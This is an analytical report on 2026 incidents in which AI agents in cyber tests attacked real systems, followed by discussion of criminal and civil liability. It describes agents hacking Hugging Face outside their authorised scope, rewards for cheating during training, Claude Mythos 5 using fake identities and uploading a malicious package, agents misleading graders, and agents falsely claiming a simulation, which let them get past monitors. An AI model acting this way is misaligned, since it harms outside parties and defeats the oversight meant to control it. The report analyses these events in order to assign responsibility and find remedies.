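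## Are these security failures or failures of the models?

The incidents were failures of both security and the models. Organisations did not properly contain or monitor agents that were good at hacking, and many of the agents carried on after writing that their actions were outside their task. The two sides mostly accept these facts but disagree about which one explains more and what developers should fix first.

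### The security view

The security view comes down to a short argument:

1. The agents got into systems by methods that security staff already know, such as using exposed passwords and excessive permissions.
2. Organisations decided how the agents ran, including which safeguards they had and whether anyone was watching.
3. Talk of "rogue AI" draws attention away from those decisions.
4. So these were ordinary security failures, and the organisations should answer for them in the ordinary way.

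Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, makes the fullest case for it in *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, written just after AISI's disclosure in August. He points out that nobody was watching the agents live at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI, and doubts that a watcher could have stopped them. He quotes the security specialist Daniel Card, who advises monitoring the agent and turning the power off if it starts hacking. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, made a similar point, saying that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". Martin also heard security veterans say they would be facing lawsuits or awaiting trial if they had tested their own tools like this.

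The first two premises hold up well. The flaws in OpenAI's package server were new, but defenders have dealt with zero-days for decades, and OpenAI accepts that such attacks "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Martin's further claim, that the harm was negligible or even zero, is hard to defend now, because Anthropic has since disclosed that one of its models deleted a real company's records.

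Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, thinks "rogue" fits badly because the agent is trying to finish a task that people gave it. But he concedes that it does so in ways those people "really don't want", which is most of what the alignment view claims, and admits that he has no good word for this. He also objects to the consultancy Booz Allen's line that "the model is now the attacker", and blames the developers' "breathless" reports for feeding this story. Newport suspects a commercial motive, since it is good business "to keep us scared instead of angry".

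The companies' conduct only partly fits that suspicion. In its first account, in July, Anthropic blamed its own operations and largely excused the model. A developer can have reasons to prefer either explanation, since a frightening model sounds powerful, but a badly configured network is easier to fix than a model that customers can't trust.

The argument establishes that the organisations are accountable, but not that the models were sound, because an incident can involve both poor security and a model that behaved badly.

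### Newport's stronger claim

Newport goes further than Martin. He thinks that any agent whose plans come from a language model will inevitably act erratically.

Newport argues that because models learn by guessing missing words, they produce text that could plausibly have appeared in their training material, and a plausible plan can still be unacceptable. A junior engineer asked to break into a test server would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose, but a model may propose the theft because it reads like a reasonable next step. Developers train models further to discourage bad outputs, but Newport considers this too crude to teach complicated human norms.

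He contrasts these agents with three AI systems that nobody expects to go rogue: Tesla's self-driving software, DeepMind's AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), and Meta's Cicero (which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy). He argues that these three systems are safe because they create and evaluate plans differently from the agents.

The comparison doesn't show this, because all three systems also had far fewer capabilities to misuse. AlphaFold takes no actions. Cicero could send messages to other players and move pieces on a board. A Tesla's software can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake. Nobody gave any of them a general-purpose computer and a task they could complete by stealing something, and a language model without tools has never broken into a server either. A commenter on Newport's essay argued that the companies behind AlphaFold and Tesla have close ties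 to language-model developers, so they could easily have adopted another planning method if it worked better for this kind of job.

An Anthropic experiment also provides direct evidence against the claim that the fault is built in. The company built a copy of a hacking test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in roughly 30%. All three models learned by predicting words, so something else must account for the difference. "Erratic" is also a poor description of the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents pursued much the same aim for days.

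Still, 30% is a terrible rate for a tool with access to other people's computers. Newport's advice not to leave such agents running unwatched for days doesn't depend on his theory of why they fail.

### What the METR and Redwood investigators found

The strongest evidence for the alignment view comes from the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Wijk and colleagues counted the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board and the 700 that joined the attack, and also looked at what the agents wrote before joining.

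The agents' instructions told them to use one specified flaw in one target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

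Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed it complied. But such restraint was rare and could be selective, since the agents in the email case were working from a hijacked machine. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

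The agents could state the rule, but doing so seldom changed what they did. This fits poorly with Martin's comparison of agents to small children who don't know right from wrong. Many also tried to mislead the automated graders about their work, though the investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will keep looking for holes in whatever their developers build.

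Someone who takes the security view can answer that skill is no use to an agent on a network with no outside connection. That is a good answer for tests that don't need one, but it's less helpful for the agents that companies sell, because an agent that handles a customer's email or software has to connect to real systems.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI gave the investigators unusual access but also defined what they could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. The investigators' report gives a slightly longer period, starting on 26 June, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the question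 of how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

The investigators could not run that model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They received about 1,300 transcripts, most of which OpenAI had selected by searching for agents that used the message board. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and nobody knows how many of the others would have joined if they had found it.

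Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents' conduct look better than it was. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

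The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is based on a check of 10 to 30 transcripts and quotations from other transcripts. This is good evidence that such awareness was common, but not enough to estimate a percentage.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but these pressures all favour OpenAI, so the report is more likely to be too gentle than too harsh.

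### Broken tasks and loose instructions

The tests were partly to blame. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of the targets using the intended flaw. This estimate is higher than OpenAI's 22%, perhaps because agents solved some of those tasks in other ways.

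Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. On the security view, OpenAI could have controlled each of these by removing the broken tasks, limiting the running time and keeping the agents apart.

Loose instructions may have contributed to the models' behaviour at AISI. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier concludes from AISI's published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. He calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded. The prompt included the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", according to a reader's comment on his post. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*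 (2026) quotes AISI's admission that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour.

The genie comparison doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, where the agents broke an explicit rule, and it only partly explains the AISI case. Employers don't tell new programmers not to invent a second identity to win an argument, but few programmers would assume they were allowed to.

People who take the alignment view can also point out that broken tasks are a normal part of work. Files go missing, links stop working, and customers ask for things that can't be done. An agent that attacks nearby systems whenever it gets stuck will therefore do so outside hacking tests too. The trouble at OpenAI began with an ordinary spreadsheet task.

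### What the training rewarded

That habit may have developed in training. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models wrote during training and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. During at least one of those runs, the model also became more likely to probe and exploit the computer systems around it.

For example, OpenAI gave an agent a practice social media site and told it to publish a post with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time. OpenAI reports that the model was rewarded in cases like this, which made it more likely to do the same kind of thing again. Another agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by studying how it responded to different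 inputs. It found a flaw that let it read the original, copied it, and was rewarded for that too.

Willison had guessed at something like this weeks earlier, when OpenAI revealed at Black Hat that the trouble had started during training. He suspected that this was the key to what went wrong. Much of this training uses tasks that a program can mark. If the program checks only the result, a model earns the same reward for theft as for an honest solution.

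The agents' habit of working together has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they kept cooperating when the tool was switched off and they were supposed to work separately. During one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data improperly, increased sharply.

OpenAI's evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The company searched its own records for the behaviour afterwards, and the outside investigators could not examine this question. A rise in the behaviour during training doesn't prove that the faulty rewards caused it, because a model that is becoming more capable might find more ways to misbehave whatever its developer rewards. The clearest test would be to train a second model without the faulty rewards and compare the two.

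Anthropic's results differ from OpenAI's. Anthropic searched its training records for the kind of biased reasoning it had seen in its incidents and found examples, but they did not become more common during training. It could not identify a single cause, though adding more training on good conduct reduced the problem. The two companies measured different behaviours, so their results don't conflict, but OpenAI's explanation may not apply to every model.

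### Replaying the AISI incident

The most obvious excuse for the models' behavior is that they took the situation for a simulation. In October 2026, AISI published an experiment that tested whether this excuse holds for Mythos 5, which had tried to slip malicious code into a real programmer's project.

AISI recreated the original test as a simulation and varied the information it gave Mythos 5. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful.

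In the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently argued that the people it was targeting were simulated, and that its reasons were invalid. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attacks, contradicting it should have reduced them. It didn't, so the belief looks more like an excuse than a cause. But the replay really was a simulation, and the model may have correctly treated the statement about a real person as part of the fiction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it was attacking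 real people.

In Anthropic's replays of the malicious package incident, by contrast, telling Mythos 5 outright that it was on the public internet made a difference. But the model's answers to later questions were unreliable. It was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

Anthropic published its own assessment of the AISI incident on the same day as AISI's, calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company also found severe overreach. Anthropic had judged its own four incidents less harshly a month earlier, stressing that Claude had never tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. Both statements can be accurate, because the September assessment expressly excluded the AISI case. But the same model did both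 of those things at AISI, so the earlier reassurance is weak evidence of what it was capable of.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replay, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models behave well only because they recognise a test, the improvement may not carry over to real work. Replays can't settle this question because they are also tests.

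### Accountability under either view

The alignment view does not excuse the developer, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. A developer chooses what to train a model on, what to reward, and when to run it. OpenAI deliberately trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Anthropic had already described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models. A company has more reason to contain its product when it knows the product has a dangerous tendency.

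Martin makes a different argument for accountability, borrowed from Jack Watling, a military analyst at the Royal United Services Institute. If a commander bombs a building believing it is full of enemy fighters, and it turns out to be full of civilians, the commander is responsible, and would be just as responsible for sending in robots. Martin points out that Western governments blamed North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack and Russia for NotPetya, both in 2017, although nobody thinks either country meant to cause all the damage that followed.

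The two views can still differ on which organisation is responsible. Martin holds AISI responsible for the July incident because it was running the agents. On the alignment view, Anthropic shares the responsibility because it trained the model that lied to a programmer.

### What each view implies for remedies

If the incidents are security failures, the remedies are better containment, live monitoring and a reliable way to stop an agent. Organisations can install much of this quickly, and AISI changed its testing rules almost at once. If the incidents are also alignment failures, the model itself needs to change, which takes longer and may not work. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and it says designing better ones is an open research problem.

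OpenAI is trying to improve both its security and its models' behaviour. It plans to add more examples of safe conduct early in training, penalise unsafe behaviour during later training, and set thresholds at which staff must step in. It will also test models that it never intends to release. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two week break from training new models* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned training run was on hold partly to "establish more evidence of alignment". This suggests that OpenAI does not think its network was the only problem.

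Some critics doubt that this is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the pause but thinks OpenAI still treats the matter as a practical engineering problem. He can't see how OpenAI will cope with later models, even if its engineering improves radically. Cotra wants minimum standards for all developers, so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. Newport would rather developers stopped relying on language models to plan.

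For hacking tests, containment should come first. As AISI puts it, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But some security controls depend on the model's honesty. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors failed in the malicious package case because they accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A firewall doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't affect what it blocks. But a firewall has to let customers' agents reach real accounts and files, so preventing harm there depends more on monitoring and on how the model behaves.

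## Can a developer be prosecuted when its agent breaks in?

A developer probably can't be prosecuted under current US law unless somebody at the company meant the agent to enter a system without authorization. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes intentional break-ins. Nothing published about the 2026 test incidents shows that anyone at a developer intended one. A person who deliberately sends an agent to attack is much easier to prosecute.

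### What the CFAA forbids

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the offence that best fits an ordinary break-in is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information from it. The computer must be a "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, and so practically every computer on the internet. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or took information worth more than $5,000.

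The statute punishes damage separately. Someone who knowingly sends code or commands intending to cause damage faces up to ten years in prison if the attack did serious harm, such as $5,000 in losses. Someone who breaks in on purpose and then recklessly damages the system faces up to five years, under the same condition. Someone who breaks in on purpose and causes damage and loss without being reckless faces up to one year for a first offence.

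Carelessness therefore matters only once there has been a deliberate act. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* says, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone."

Under the Justice Department's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The evidence could be a security barrier (even one that failed), a message telling the defendant to keep out, or the defendant's own words. The department can change this policy without Congress's approval, but the statute would still contain the word "intentionally".

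Under the policy, prosecutors also should not charge people for good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. That exception fits OpenAI's purpose in running the test, but it doesn't fit what happened at Hugging Face, because the agents went there to cheat.

### The elements applied to Hugging Face

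The table takes the basic offence first and then damage, which matters only for the more serious charges.

| What prosecutors must prove | Facts at Hugging Face | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A person or company committed the act | The statute counts a corporation as a person, but the agents chose the target | Disputed |
| The machine was a protected computer | Commercial servers on the internet | Yes |
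| The access was unauthorised | Agents used other people's tokens and exploited flaws | Yes |
| The intruder obtained information | Private code, credentials and customer datasets | Yes |
| The defendant intended the access | No published evidence that any employee did | No |
| The defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended | No |
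| The intrusion caused damage | Agents installed a remote-control program, and Hugging Face rebuilt machines | Probably |

The act itself is easy to prove, but the state of mind is difficult because, as *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

The timing also helps OpenAI, because the company never let its agents continue after learning they were inside Hugging Face. If its staff had learned of the attack on 11 July and allowed the test to finish, a prosecutor would have a far better case for what happened over the next two days.

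### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, it "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

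He is right about the indictment. Some of the agents even wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and attacked it anyway. This is the kind of evidence the charging policy calls for, and it would be very damaging in court if a human hacker had written it.

But replacing the agent with an employee also supplies the missing intent, because it assumes that the agent's intention counts in law as a person's does. The essay on whether OpenAI hacked Hugging Face criticises the legal news site Above the Law for making this assumption directly, by treating the model as the one who intended the break-in. That would amount to giving the model legal personhood, and would leave prosecutors with a defendant that has no money and can't go to prison.

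Ohm himself warns that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His thought experiment is a better argument that the law has a gap than that OpenAI should be charged today.

Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, thinks the current statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), doesn't fit. He told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these hacks. Kiran Raj, another former senior official at the department, reaches the same conclusion in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). He expects that even if an agent intends something, its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

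### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute to it the acts and intentions of the people who work for it. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime if an employee commits it in the course of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1909, in a case about illegal railroad rebates. Later courts have applied it even when the employee disobeyed instructions.

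This makes Ohm's comparison more troubling. If OpenAI's engineers had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, the company could be guilty even if its managers had forbidden it. A company that gives the same work to software is much less exposed to prosecution.

The word "agent" causes some confusion here because in law it means a person who agrees to act on another's behalf. American agency law has generally treated a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. When an employee breaks into a computer, the court attributes the employee's crime to the company, but when an AI agent breaks in, there is no employee's crime to attribute.

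Prosecutors could try to prove what the company knew by combining what different employees knew, which some US courts have allowed. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using the internet without permission in May, and on-call staff saw them using the package server as a way into the network in June. Together, these facts show that the company knew its agents were getting out, but not that anybody knew they would enter Hugging Face. Courts have also been much more reluctant to find that a company had an intention by combining the states of mind of several innocent employees.

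The most damaging evidence against OpenAI would be a message showing that staff knew in May that agents were logging in with Hugging Face users' tokens and still let similar tests go ahead. No such message has become public. Internal messages could settle what staff knew, and *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to keep its evidence.

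### Whether knowing the risk is enough

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first developer whose agent broke out could say it didn't know this might happen. After several incidents, he finds it hard to see how another developer would not be "at a minimum knowing".

American criminal law usually distinguishes several states of mind. People intend a result when they are trying to bring it about, know it will happen when they are practically certain of it, and are reckless when they are aware of a serious risk and take it anyway. A string of incidents proves that a developer is aware of the risk, so Kajunju's point is a good argument for recklessness. Knowledge is harder to prove, and intention is harder still.

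His case is stronger when a developer runs many tests. At the break-in rate from Anthropic's first search, a developer that starts another 100,000 independent runs under the same conditions has about a 99% chance of at least one break-in, which is close to practical certainty.

However, a construction company with a large enough workforce can also predict that somebody will eventually die on one of its sites. Prosecutors might charge it over poor safety, but they wouldn't normally say it knowingly killed that worker. Knowing that something will probably happen somewhere is different from knowing about a particular event, and the CFAA requires that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer. The old rate is also no longer a good guide once a developer seals its test environments.

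Most of the 2026 cases also happened without a prior public warning, though AISI's agents began attacking outsiders four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Kajunju's argument will be much stronger against a developer that has the same accident in 2027, because that developer will have been warned.

A developer that deliberately avoids learning whether its agent has broken in takes a bigger legal risk than one that simply doesn't know. US courts can treat defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps not to confirm it. A company that deleted its network logs because it expected to find break-ins in them might meet that test, but one that never thought to check the logs would not.

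This distinction also matters for California's civil lawsuit against OpenAI. The state alleges that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). If the state proves this, it will have strong evidence of carelessness, and perhaps of recklessness. But missed warnings are, if anything, evidence that staff didn't know.

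Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". The CFAA's recklessness offence doesn't seem to be one of them, because it applies only if the intruder broke in on purpose.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change this with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Any developer that runs capture-the-flag tests knows its agent could hack, so trials would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Bailey doubts that amending the statute would help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral".

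### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

The answer is similar in British law. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

Under the Act, the intention need not concern any particular computer, so a prosecutor would not have to show that a developer had Hugging Face in mind. That removes one objection to Kajunju's argument. But the developer must still have intended some access that it knew was unauthorised. AISI's staff intended their agents to break into simulated computers, which they were entitled to permit.

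Section 3 of the Act, which deals with impairing a computer, comes closer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, and "causing an act to be done" counts as doing it, which could well cover someone who launches an agent. But the person must know at the time that the act is unauthorised, and staff who believe their agents are attacking only a simulation don't know that.

### What prosecutors have said and done

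By late September the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the developers, according to Tucker. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but shouldn't punish those who lawfully build something that a criminal then alters and spreads. By that standard the FBI would leave OpenAI alone, but Patel's remarks don't really address OpenAI's case, in which no outside criminal was involved.

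Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The White House has issued an executive order that cites the CFAA and directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to access computers illegally.

Some politicians think existing law would be enough if officials used it. At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison named the CFAA among the laws that might already apply (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). At the same hearing, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said the incidents "trace back to human decisions", such as who designed the sandboxes and issued the credentials. This is true, but none of those decisions was to enter Hugging Face. Chilson's standard was "reasonable care", which belongs to civil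 law more than to the CFAA.

### People who send an agent to attack

These difficulties do not protect the groups that used agents against Taiwan's government or stole data from AI companies' customers from prosecution. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that the Hugging Face case had neither a malicious person starting the attack nor step-by-step human direction. A malicious person starting the attack is enough, because that person intends the break-in and uses the agent as a tool, much like the password-guessing programs that hackers have used for decades.

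Someone who tells an agent to find exposed credentials and use them intends unauthorised access, even if the agent picks the companies. The CFAA also punishes attempts, so the person behind the unsuccessful attack on Perplexity could face charges if the police can find them.

The developer of the model used in such an attack is usually very hard to prosecute. Prosecutors who charge someone with helping a crime generally have to prove a specific intent to further it, and Just Security notes that this is difficult when a tool has so many legitimate uses.

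The harder cases involve people who start out innocent. Suppose a user asks an agent for government statistics, and the agent guesses a password to get them. The user didn't intend anything illegal. But if the user then reads what the agent did and tells it to fetch another table the same way, the user intends the next access.

The same reasoning applies to staff who watch a test live. If they see the agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue, an accident could become a crime. Live monitoring therefore reduces a developer's legal risk only if the people watching are prepared to stop the run.

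## Can victims sue the developer and win?

A hacked company can sue the developer for negligence, and it has a fair chance of winning if the agent damaged its data. Purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating an agent that only read or copied files, would be harder to recover. No victim of the 2026 test incidents has publicly sued. The plaintiffs so far are advocacy groups and the state of California, and none is seeking compensation for a victim.

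### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI's company and foundation on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites CNBC's view that this seems to be the first public lawsuit against an AI developer over damage done by its rogue agents.

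Only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can sue under that statute, and LASST is neither. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws. Private plaintiffs under that law must themselves have lost money or property. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an insurer's policy. OpenAI can respond that briefing people on AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

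LASST also has to prove knowledge, because the anti-hacking statute applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The lack of proof of knowledge also protects OpenAI from prosecution. LASST cites a California law, in force since 1 January, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Even so, LASST must still prove knowledge, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

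LASST wants an injunction rather than money. Its proposed order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers. OpenAI didn't know about the Hugging Face attack until it was over, so this part of the order might not have prevented it. LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which could cover how OpenAI sets up its tests. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

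California's case, filed on 16 November, is stronger. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose an exploitable environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole community. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing its dangers. The state similarly argues that OpenAI knew of the danger, because it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

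The other claim is that OpenAI misled its users and the public about how safely it ran its tests. In August, MLex (2026) reported that some observers doubted whether consumer protection law suited internal tests of noncommercial products. This claim partly avoids that problem because, although nobody bought the research prototype, people were paying for OpenAI's other products while the company assured the public that it monitored its tests.

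*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop the harm, give up profits, and pay $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

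According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that California's suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". Four nonprofits had just prepared a case against several of those labs. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is one of the lawyers. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", but a forecast of future harm is poor evidence that the nonprofits have already lost money.

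All three cases appear to be at an early stage, without a ruling, so their claims are still allegations. However, OpenAI's published reports support much of the complaints' account of the attack.

### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff because it owned the hacked systems and paid for the repairs. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, instead of suing, the company asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full records, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

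Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the two companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that his company wasn't big enough to fight the leading AI developers in court. Whitmer has also said there are "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. Hugging Face is a platform where AI companies share their work, so it has a lot to lose from a long lawsuit against one of them.

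Hugging Face can still change its mind and sue. The federal hacking statute, for example, gives victims two years to file, so Hugging Face has until July 2028 to sue under that law.

### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is civil liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of damage the law compensates. As in other civil cases, they have to show only that each of these is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

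Anthropic's malicious-package incident is a useful test case. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a package to PyPI, and 15 systems belonging to security vendors ran it. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database. Suppose that vendor sues in California, where Anthropic is based.

**Duty.** People in California generally owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct could foreseeably injure. Anthropic had told a capable model to hack and had switched off its usual filters, so harm to strangers was foreseeable if the model got out. Anthropic could reply that the harm came about in a bizarre way. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the incident, points out that the model did not know about the 15 systems, which fetched the package "in the ordinary course". But usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and attackers have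 been planting malicious packages in public registries for years.

**Breach.** American courts sometimes judge care by a formula from the judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Anthropic's first review found six break-ins in 141,006 runs, and the company believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented them. A $10,000 check of every network path would have been worth making if the average break-in cost its victim more than about $1,700, and investigating even a small intrusion can easily cost that much.

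The calculation relies on hindsight, because Anthropic didn't know the break-in rate beforehand. Anthropic also believed that Irregular had sealed the environment, and it had little public warning, since it stopped its cyber tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. However, the model took well over a thousand actions between reaching the real internet and publishing the package, so an alarm on outside connections would have left plenty of time to stop it.

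Anthropic might also argue, as OpenAI has in its own defence, that other developers ran similar tests. That argument carries some weight, but Judge Learned Hand rejected it as a complete defence in a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, because a whole industry can be careless.

To prove causation, the vendor would have to show that it would have escaped harm if Anthropic had taken care. That is easy, because the model could not have uploaded anything without an internet connection. Anthropic would probably blame the vendor's scanner, which ran untrusted code while holding credentials for a live database. In California, the vendor's own fault would normally reduce the compensation rather than defeat the claim. If the vendor lost $200,000 and a jury put 40% of the fault on the vendor, it would recover at most $120,000.

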